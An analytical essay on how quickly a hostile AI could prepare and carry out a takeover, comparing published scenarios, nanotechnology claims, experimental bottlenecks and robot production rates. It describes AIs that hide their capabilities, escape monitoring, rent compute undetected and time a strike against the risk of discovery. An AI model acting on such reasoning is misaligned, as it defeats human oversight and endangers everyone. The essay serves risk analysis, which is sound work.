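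Human caution made the crash worse. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, held with trading firms. Many had stopped buying because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% in the minute before they reached their lowest point, and buyers did not put up even the roughly $25 million needed to stop the fall. Each firm had a good reason to wait for confirmation, but so many waited at once that sellers ran out of buyers.

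The cause remains disputed. CME Group points out that the fund company made less than 5% of the sales in the worst three and a half minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits an idea Chin takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow that in complex, tightly connected systems, parts that each seem to work as intended can together cause a disaster.

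Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had more warning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a technician who did not copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. From 8:01 am on 1 August 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

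In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where it came from, and the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. According to the SEC, one attempted fix made the problem worse because staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

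### What slows human perpetrators, and would it slow an AI?

Human perpetrators have to move people and equipment. Operation Reinhard depended on trains, and the German army's need for them interrupted deportations for a few weeks in the early summer of 1942. An AI working through computers could avoid much of this delay, since software travels over networks that already exist. But it would face the same transport delays as anyone else whenever it needed to move physical things.

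John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News that the leading AI models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host an escaped copy. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, thinks an AI could rent computers from a provider that did not know its customer was an AI. Both could be right, in which case an escaped system might move between data centres quickly but have only a limited number to choose from, which would help anyone searching for it.

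People need sleep, and killing can distress even those willing to do it. Nazi leaders turned to gas partly because they worried about the strain on men who shot civilians at close range. An AI could work through the night without tiring, although its machines could still break down or lose power.

Large crimes usually need many people, any of whom might refuse to take part, tell someone or change sides. The June revolt in Chile failed while Prats commanded the army, and the September coup succeeded after he had left. But often fewer people refuse than one would hope. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander offered to excuse his older men from a massacre in the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at first.

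An AI might replace many human accomplices with copies of itself, which would have little reason to betray one another if they shared the same aims. It would still need people for work that machines could not do. Those people could not refuse on principle if they did not know they were working for an AI, but anyone who became suspicious could warn others.

Victims and outsiders can also fight back. In July 1994 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, defeated the government responsible for the genocide, but only after about 100 days of killing. Prisoners at the Treblinka and Sobibor camps revolted in 1943, after the Nazis had murdered most of the Jews they sent there. Resistance could slow an AI too, if people had enough time to organise it.

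Governments removed most of these obstacles from nuclear war in advance. The missiles are ready to launch, the crews have trained to obey quickly, and in the United States the president alone can give the order. An officer such as Petrov can still interrupt the process, but it no longer requires thousands of people to cooperate for months. Most catastrophes made or spread by people have taken months to decades, while a nuclear war could cause its worst damage within hours of one person's decision. A catastrophe can therefore be too fast to stop even when no AI is involved.

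## How quickly does a hostile AI act in the published scenarios?

The published scenarios of an AI attack differ widely in speed. The killing takes a second in one, hours in another and years in a third, and some authors give no dates for the preparation. Four scenarios come up most often: Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*; Yudkowsky's in *AGI Ruin* (2022); the story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025); and *AI 2027* (2025), a dated forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

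| Scenario | Preparation time | Strike time |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | not given | not given for a direct attack |
| *AGI Ruin* | not given | one second |
| Sable | more than 5 months before a pandemic | no single strike; about 2½ years of pandemic |
| *AI 2027*, the worse of two endings | almost 3 years | hours |

The strike times here run until most people are dead, because the authors rarely say when the point of no return comes.

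### The scenarios and their dates

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself and then enters a covert phase, in which it makes plans, gathers resources and hides how capable it has become. The overt phase begins once it no longer needs secrecy, and may open with a strike against people and any automated defences they have built. Bostrom doesn't say how long the covert phase or the strike would last. In a different ending, the AI doesn't attack anyone but covers the Earth's surface with its own installations, perhaps within days or weeks.

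*AGI Ruin* lists Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. He writes that losing a conflict with a powerful enough system looks at least as deadly as if everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". His example is a swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and act on a timer. That one second covers only the last step, and he doesn't say how long the AI would need to invent the machines or how long they would take to spread.

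He calls the example a lower bound. If a person can think of an attack that would work, a superintelligence should be able to find one at least as good.

The Sable story, summarized in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most detailed timeline. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve math problems, and Sable uses part of the run to plan how to shape its own later training. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to customers. Copies of Sable begin to cooperate, and one is soon running unmonitored on computers that Galvanic does not control. The copies spend two months gathering money and helpers, and after another three months Sable's main concern is competition from other AIs.

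Then a pandemic begins, apparently through a researcher's mistake, and kills 10% of the world's population within six months. It returns over the next two years, while robots take over the work of people who have died. Sable does not become superintelligent until about three years after the 16-hour run. It is hard to identify a first openly hostile act in this story, since doctors rely on copies of Sable to design the treatments.

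AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in its 16-hour run. The estimate counts each of Sable's thoughts as one English word and assumes that people think 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. Each chip produces 100 thoughts a second, 30 times the human rate, so a single chip would get through about 30 days of human thinking in the run. The rest of the 14,000 years comes from having 200,000 chips. Their work adds up to one very long train of thought only if the chips can share what they learn almost perfectly, as the book supposes. The video uses many separate copies instead, which is closer to how current systems run.

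Yudkowsky and Soares did not mean Sable's timeline as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they say they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They think Sable could plausibly have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence, but that a faster story would have felt less believable. According to SuperSummary, the only part they offer as a prediction is that humanity loses.

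*AI 2027* does try to forecast, though it presents its scenario as one possible course of events. In the worse ending, an AI is working against its developers by autumn 2027. Staff soon find evidence of this, but the company keeps using the AI. Over the next two and a half years, AI systems win the trust of governments and build a robot economy in full view of the public. In mid-2030 they kill most people within hours, using a biological weapon that has already spread, and drones hunt down the survivors.

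People in that scenario have almost three years' warning. The factories are public, but their eventual purpose is secret. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time matters only if humanity uses it to change course.

### Why hide for months and strike in a second?

An AI that expects to win eventually has little reason to show its intentions early. Once people know they are under attack, they can disconnect computers, search for copies of the AI and build defences, but until then the AI can use their money, networks and help. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system that behaved well while it was weak turns on people because it has become strong enough. The AI has a similar reason to strike everyone at once, since that leaves nobody time to try something it had not foreseen.

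In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2021, Yudkowsky described an AI that stays quiet while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and acts only when a little more certainty is no longer worth the delay. He wrote that people might already be doomed and spend a week with no idea that anything had happened. In that case the point of no return comes before the first openly hostile act, so any useful warning has to come from the AI's preparations. Whether the strike itself takes a second or a month doesn't change the outcome.

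How long such an AI would wait depends partly on how likely people are to catch it. Suppose it would succeed 90% of the time if it struck today, and each month of preparation halves its chance of failing. Suppose also that each month there is a 1% chance that people discover the plan and stop it. After n months,

chance of success = 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.1/2ⁿ)

The AI's chance of success is 94.1% if it strikes after one month, 95.6% after two, 95.8% after three and 95.5% after four, so its best time to strike is after three months. If the chance of discovery were 5% a month, its best time would be after one month, with a chance of success barely above 90%. At 10% a month, its best time would be immediately. Better monitoring therefore lowers the AI's chance of success but also gives it reason to attack sooner.

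Competition could also push an AI to act sooner. *AGI Ruin* estimates that two years after one group has an AI able to destroy the world, five other groups will have one. An AI that waited too long might face an equally capable rival, or its developers might replace it with a newer model. In the exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might escape early for reasons like these and that people might notice. He also thought an AI might plot quite openly at first, before it understood that it should hide. He expected its developers to see the plotting stop and conclude that they had fixed the problem.

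Yudkowsky and Soares mention a historical precedent for a sudden ending after long secret work. On 6 August 1945, most of the world learned of the atomic bomb from the news that one had fallen on Japan. The Manhattan Project had been building it for about three years, though the secrecy was far from perfect. Soviet spies had reported on the project, and its scientists needed a full-scale test in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. People saw the flash from well over a hundred miles away, and the army told them that an ammunition store had exploded. Hardly anyone who saw such signs could have known what they meant.

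### What an instant strike takes for granted

For everyone to die at the same moment, several things must already be true:

- The AI has put the means of attack in place all over the world, and they work.
- Nobody has discovered them, or nobody who has can stop them.
- Nobody will survive who could fight back or build a rival AI.
- The AI no longer needs people to keep its computers running.

The means of attack are hard to test in secret. *AGI Ruin* argues that people get only one try at making a dangerously capable AI safe, because a serious failure kills everyone. An attacker that depends on surprise faces a similar limit. It can rehearse parts of its plan, but a full rehearsal would reveal it, and a failed attack would turn the whole world against it. A superintelligence might be able to predict the result, but that is a further assumption, and a large one for a plan that has to reach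 eight billion people in every kind of place.

Survivors are a smaller difficulty, but they lengthen the timetable. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the people left in bunkers and submarines. Even the discussion of simultaneous death on the book's website covers only "almost every human", with an exception for someone who has spent the past month in a submarine.

The need for human labour is the most serious obstacle to a quick attack. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* quotes Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying in the same second and points out that winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. Without them, it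 would soon run out of electricity.

In two of the four scenarios, the AI can move only as fast as it can replace the human workers it depends on. SuperSummary describes Sable looking for a way to weaken humanity while preserving the infrastructure the AI still needs, and the killing goes on for years while robots take over the work. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy is in place before the attack. The AI in *AGI Ruin* escapes this limit only because the microscopic machines it uses as a weapon can also build whatever it needs without people, so whether such machines are possible directly affects how fast an AI could act.

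### The dispute over nanotechnology

Nanotechnology here means molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves and build other things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out designs for them in *Nanosystems* (1992), but nobody has built one.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement on the book's website, argues that biology already shows that something like this can exist. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to think evolution reached the limit, since aircraft carry far heavier loads than birds do. Drexler calculated that artificial machines could double their numbers every hour, which would turn one machine into almost 17 million in a day. The supplement also cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that the fastest machines could multiply enough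 to block out the sky in less than three days. Even here the growth takes days, so people could die in the same second only if the machines had spread unnoticed first.

Little has been achieved in practice. Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. Its publications were theory and computer simulation. The one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, had to see the atoms on a diamond surface before it could try to add any. After ten months it had a few blurred images. It then switched to silicon, an easier material, and operated a simple switch by pushing on atoms. The collaboration seems to have ended by the early 2010s.

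A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. He said that scientists had first arranged single atoms on a surface 33 years earlier, and nobody had yet used the technique to build even a crude three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts had been wrong about dates before, including Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

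Yudkowsky answered that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" for his imagined machines because it made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble diamond. He preferred "covalently bonded" bacteria. The physicist replied that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons, so the new name did not distinguish the machines from living things. A second argument followed over Yudkowsky's repeated claim that only weak forces hold proteins together. In fact, strong bonds link the chain of a protein, and a mixture of mostly weaker ones keeps it folded. Yudkowsky said his critic had misread him, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* now states the distinction in a footnote. The chemistry affects how far readers should trust the argument, but it can't be used to estimate how long the invention would take.

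Several commenters thought the review had answered the wrong question, because human scientists' limited progress didn't show what a superintelligence could do. One asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years, and put the chance at about 50% for some very powerful nanofactory and 5% for one made of diamond-like material, calling both figures wild guesses. Another pointed out that Drexler had chosen diamond as a deliberately hard test case, so failure with diamond is weaker evidence about easier materials. The physicist still doubted that a million superintelligences could do it in a year, mainly because of the experiments and laboratories they would need.

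The commenters are right that 60 years of human research is a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would take, but that doesn't mean it would be quick. Even the more optimistic commenter was thinking in years, assumed a whole nation of obedient human helpers, and agreed that secrecy would slow the project down. Years of preparation on that scale would give people plenty of chances to notice.

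The physicist's review also weakens the lower bound. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could do at least as well as the best attack a person can describe, but this holds only if the attack he describes would work. If the machines are impossible, or would take decades to develop, his example no longer sets a minimum for the AI's abilities. Other attacks may be just as fast, but each would need its own supporting argument.

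Commenters disagreed about how much that should matter. One argued that people who have cited a mechanism many times should become at least a little less confident in their conclusion if the mechanism turns out not to work. Others replied that the mechanism was only an example, and that the prediction rested on the AI being much cleverer than its opponents. That reply gives some support to the claim that humanity would lose, but much less to the claim that it would lose in a second, because that speed depended on the self-copying machines.

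### Did the 2025 book give up on nanotechnology?

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without giving the AI a general ability to build things atom by atom. They wanted to show that it could win without an overwhelming technical advantage. One reader praised the book because Yudkowsky had dropped his long-standing focus on exotic nanotechnology as the main threat, which is true of the takeover in the story.

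Yudkowsky and Soares have not abandoned the idea, however. In SuperSummary's account of the book, Sable becomes superintelligent and then spends about a week developing molecular factories that outdo anything in nature. By then its robots are throughout the economy and the human population is shrinking. The supplement again describes almost everyone dying simultaneously, and says a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing to be fairly short, but they call this their best guess and say the book's argument doesn't depend on it.

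The timetable is much longer without nanotechnology. In *AGI Ruin*, where nanotechnology is available from the start, Yudkowsky describes an attack that takes a single second. His scenario with Soares leaves it out and takes months of recruiting, a pandemic and more than two years of replacing workers with robots. They say they could have chosen a quicker story, but the difference shows that much of the speed in *AGI Ruin* came from one speculative invention.

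### From competence to control

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that takeover scenarios, including Yudkowsky's, tend to show that an AI would be very competent and then assume that it could take control. The critic also argued that weapons take years to develop and test, and questioned whether an AI could get large numbers of people to do what it wanted. Napoleon and Genghis Khan rose through personal presence, a record of victories and people's willingness to follow them, as well as intelligence. An AI that communicated through text and video might have to rely on bribes and threats, and governments could freeze its money. If it used a human leader as its public face, it would depend on that person's loyalty, and if it openly held territory, other countries could blockade it.

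A commenter replied that many people in history have held power through somebody else on the throne, and that an AI trained on the whole internet and on conversations with millions of people would have had plenty of practice at persuasion. The commenter added that some people would willingly follow a charismatic AI, and gave the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was conscious.

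Those are good reasons to think an AI could find helpers. They are weaker evidence that it could control a country, and little evidence of how soon it could do so. A person still needs time to read a message, come to trust the sender and do the work, however quickly the AI wrote it. In the story, Sable's copies spend two months befriending lonely people, taking freelance jobs and influencing lobbyists, and any of those people might have told someone about it.

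## Can greater intelligence shorten the experiments and building an attack would need?

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people still has to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive and concrete to set. Critics of fast-attack scenarios base much of their case on such delays. Physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is, which writers on the subject call the experimental bottleneck, and manufacturing and transport add further delays. If the critics are right, an attack that needed new technology would take months or years to prepare, and some of the work would happen in laboratories and factories where people might notice it.

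### Thinking is only part of research

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a story in which the first smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly expected "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

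Kelly's main example was ageing. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain enough data. The rest would have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. A computer might simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but somebody would then have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly expected AI to speed up science but denied that it could make discoveries instant.

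The time experiments take limits how much faster thinking can shorten a project. If experiments take up half of a ten-year project and thinking the other half, infinitely fast thought would cut the project to five years. If experiments take up only a tenth, it would cut the project to one year. A cleverer researcher might also need fewer experiments, which would save more time.

In *Contra EY* (2022), Nikita Sokolsky made a similar argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He compared some famously quick engineering projects with the time new technologies had needed to mature.

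| Project | What Sokolsky counts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | genetic sequence of the virus to first batch | 45 days |
| *Spirit of St. Louis* aircraft | design and construction | 60 days |
| P-80 jet fighter | design and construction | 143 days |
| First nuclear submarine | start of the project to launch | 3.2 years |
| Aeroplanes | the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 years |
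| mRNA vaccines | first synthesis to mass production | 36 years |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 years |
| Submarines | early prototype to first sinking of a warship | 63 years |

The quick projects improved on things engineers already knew how to make. An AI that wanted to invent self-copying microscopic machines would be closer to the position of the Wright brothers. Until it succeeded, it would need people to do its laboratory work. Sokolsky predicted that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human labour.

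His slow examples probably overstate the delay. One commenter pointed out that for years few people worked on some of these technologies, including submarines. The 40 years he counts for the atomic bomb start with relativity in 1905, but scientists didn't discover nuclear fission until December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. Most of the 27 years he counts for aeroplanes came after the Wright brothers' first flight.

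Moderna had a first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine in 45 days, but regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, and much of the wait was for trials of its safety and effectiveness. An attacker wouldn't need to show that its invention was safe, but would still need to know that it worked. Even the quickest projects in the table took weeks or months, and they had willing workers and no need to hide from the whole world.

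### The six links in Luuk's argument

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the most detailed version of the argument. He sets out a chain of six conditions for a fast catastrophe, some of which can be met either quickly (within a couple of weeks) or slowly (over months or years).

| Link | Condition | Fast version | Slower or harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent system exists | | |
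| T2 | It has the knowledge it needs | it knows enough at the start (T2a) | it does not (T2b) |
| T3 | It acquires any missing knowledge | quickly (T3a) | slowly (T3b) |
| T4 | It turns knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe | quickly (T4a) | slowly (T4b) |
| T5 | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause one | | |
| T6 | It uses that ability against people | quickly (T6a) | eventually (T6b) or never (T6c) |

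In symbols, a fast catastrophe follows from

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

These conditions are sufficient, and Luuk doesn't claim that they are necessary. An experiment that ran out of control could cause a catastrophe without any hostile intent. He describes three routes through the chain:

- Disaster waiting to happen: the dangerous equipment already exists, and the system only needs to get past whatever controls access to it.
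- Digital escalation: everything that matters is on computers, so the system can learn what it needs and take control quickly.
- Physical invention: the system has to develop something new and test it in the physical world.

Luuk thinks physical invention usually fails at T3a, however intelligent the system is. He compares the system to Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but could not have arrived at the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements of planets and light that other people made over the next two thousand years. In Luuk's own industry, chemists need days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and trials on patients take years.

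Luuk also writes a system's ability to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge, C is control, and each runs from 0 to 1. An official who follows a manual can have a large effect through KC with little intelligence, and a dictator can do enormous harm through C alone. Suppose a system has I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1, which gives a total of 0.175. Doubling its intelligence raises the total to 0.2, while doubling its control raises it to 0.35. Control appears in every term, so the formula favours control by construction. Luuk offers it as an accounting device and doesn't treat it as a measured law.

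### How much time does a better guess save?

A more intelligent researcher could save time by choosing experiments better, and Luuk's model puts a number on the saving. The researcher faces a pile of untested hypotheses, of which a share r would prove useful. With probability b, which stands for search skill, the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pile. Otherwise the researcher picks one at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that the next test is useful is therefore

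b + (1 − b)r

The speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of two such chances:

speed-up = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

Luuk uses b = 0.9 for a superintelligence and b = 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, and the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and it is 8.3 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

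| Share of useful hypotheses | Tests per useful result, b = 0.1 | Tests per useful result, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| almost none | 10.0 | 1.1 | 9.0 |

Suppose an invention needs ten useful results in a row, one hypothesis in a hundred is useful and each test takes a month. The ordinary researcher would need about 92 months, or more than seven and a half years, and the superintelligence about 11 months. If each test took a minute, they would need about 92 minutes and 11 minutes. The superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast in both cases, but people would have about 11 months to notice its project if each test took a month and only about 11 minutes if each took a minute.

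Luuk then ran a computer simulation with 100 hypotheses that might matter. A searcher could test some of them only after confirming others, and in most scenarios Luuk added many dead ends. He ran searchers of five skill levels through six scenarios, 100 times each. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. The table gives the average time each searcher needed to make every discovery available to it.

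| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | Perfect searcher | Speed-up, 0.9 against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with dead ends added | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

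When Luuk added dead ends to the easiest scenario, the superintelligence's speed-up over the ordinary searcher rose from 1.8 to 7.5. The superintelligence took slightly longer than before, but the ordinary searcher slowed far more, from 22 units to 98. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and in the physical world a hard search means waiting for tests.

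He also concludes that approval delays hold back a superintelligence disproportionately. In the digital scenario, the delays made the superintelligence take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary searcher 1.6 times as long. But they added less time for the superintelligence (about 41 units) than for the ordinary searcher (about 56), and the superintelligence still finished first. For people who need time to respond, the added time matters more than the ratio. The simulation also assumes that no searcher can get around an approval, for instance by stealing somebody's credentials.

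### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 follows from the skill levels Luuk chose. Against a searcher that picked almost at random (b = 0.0009), the same superintelligence was up to 82.4 times as fast, with a theoretical ceiling of 1,000. Nobody has measured b for human scientists or a future AI, so the figure of 9 can't be used to estimate how much faster than human scientists a real system could be.

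A more robust version of the argument doesn't need b. Even a perfect searcher could save only the time that people spend on tests that lead nowhere. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Perfect foresight could spare developers the nine failures, but the tenth drug would still have to go through its trials.

The gap between 9.4 and 902 units also comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. He calls the fixed length of each test the model's strongest commitment. He thinks anyone who invents a quicker test must first check that it works, which also takes time. He concedes that better instruments could then make all later tests much faster, and the simulation leaves this out.

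The simulation also leaves out parallel tests, since each searcher tests one hypothesis at a time. Luuk discusses parallel work only in the text, where he argues that running many experiments at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner, that later experiments often depend on earlier ones, and that large laboratories need money and permission.

Parallel tests could still save a lot of time. If a laboratory ran 20 independent tests at once, each with the ordinary researcher's 19% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.81²⁰, or about 98.5%. The laboratory would usually get its next result as quickly as a perfect researcher running one test at a time. But if each experiment depended on the previous result, both would need at least ten rounds to get ten results. The time needed to prepare an attack would depend on how many of these rounds it required and how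 long each one took, and Luuk doesn't estimate either figure for a real technology.

### Could an AI do without new tests?

People may already know enough that an AI would only have to combine existing findings. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) is sceptical about rapid progress but predicts that an AI will find many discoveries in the existing scientific literature, because no person can read it all. For instance, a drug that failed against one illness might work against another. A commenter on *Contra EY* argued that an AI that appeared in 1760 would have needed many experiments to work out the laws of physics, while one that appears now can look them up.

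Luuk accepts that the experimental bottleneck disappears if existing knowledge is enough. The system would then go straight from T2a to T4, and the time it needed would depend on how quickly it could gain control. Sokolsky was less worried. He argued that if a catastrophe needs no new technology, people could already cause it without an AI, so an AI would only somewhat increase the danger. "Somewhat" seems too weak, as one of his commenters objected. A person can in principle calculate a million digits of pi by hand, but a computer makes it trivial, and an AI might similarly make it much easier to cause a catastrophe with technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons.

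Reasoning might replace tests as well. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to work out by experiment. Forethought estimates that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one. AlphaFold is the best evidence against a strict reading of thinkism, but it still depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting. Sokolsky also noted that the version he discussed predicted only one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change shape.

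Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. His example shows how long confirmation can take, but an attacker could act on a correct theory without waiting for confirmation. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima trusted their calculations enough to skip a full-scale test. (The New Mexico test was of a different design, which used plutonium.) However, their confidence rested on years of laboratory measurements, and they could have tolerated a failure, which would ruin an attack that relied on surprise.

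### Laboratories that run themselves

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software decides what to try next. In 2025, a team at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow. It measures the reaction every half-second while conditions change, whereas earlier systems waited for each reaction to finish before measuring. The team reported that it collects at least ten times as much data in the same time. Luuk's simulation leaves out this kind of improvement.

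Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 experiments for one of Ginkgo's automated laboratories and cut the cost of making a common test protein by 40%. The laboratory ran the experiments in six rounds averaging about 6,000 each, so GPT-5 had to wait for results only a handful of times, far fewer than if it had tested one idea after another. People still had to prepare materials and look after the equipment.

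Both laboratories worked on problems in which a robot could prepare a sample cheaply and get an answer quickly. Neither result suggests a way to speed up an experiment whose effect takes a month to appear. But they show that an estimate based on one human scientist at one bench could greatly overstate the time needed.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to overcome most such limits and produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If experiments were scarce, they argue, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on planning the best ones. To allow for physical limits, they treat research effort as

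C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical work and equipment. If P stays the same, ten times the research effort takes about 27 times the thinking. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total, so they consider a factor of 27 easily affordable.

This formula assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Luuk assumes that thought can only help to choose the right experiment. Neither assumption will hold in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. They write that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" in that version.

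Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly even if medicine stood still. Such uneven progress would do less to speed up an attack, which has to wait for its slowest essential step. An attacker could look for a plan with few slow steps, but it would have to rely on the technology available by then.

### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

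A finished design still has to be built, and an AI that meant to outlive people would also need machines to do their work. In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky uses the example of a pencil, whose wood, graphite, rubber, lacquer and metal come from several countries through supply chains that employ tens of millions of people. He also quotes a commenter who explained that no factory runs entirely without people and that even a highly automated one needs physical changes before it can make a different product. A computer chip spends about 14 to 24 weeks in production. The commenter thought a superintelligence might shorten that, but would first have to design, build and install faster machines.

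Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

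Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots, so their figures describe the early growth in production better than the later stages.

Forethought gives examples of how fast production could grow once robots and AI do most of the work. In one, automated factories could build as many factories again in two years if all of them worked on expansion. Only three-quarters do, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot works almost around the clock, replaces $250,000 of human labour a year and costs $25,000 a year to run. It pays for itself in less than six months, so its owner could double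 the number of robots in that time if the factories could supply them. Forethought also reports that a guest on its podcast used data on what industries buy from one another to estimate a doubling time of about a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also use biology to estimate an upper limit, suggesting that peak industrial growth might be about as fast as the growth of a fruit fly population. Under ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week, and each fly can sense, move and digest food. However, nobody has built a machine that reproduces like a fly.

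To see what these rates would mean, suppose an AI controls 10 million capable robots and needs 200 million. That many could replace a billion workers if each robot worked five times as many hours as a person.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time from 10 million to 200 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that build factories | 2½ years | 11 years |
| Trade between industries | 1 year | 4 years and 4 months |
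| Robots that pay for themselves | 6 months | 2 years and 2 months |
| Fruit flies | 1 week | 1 month |

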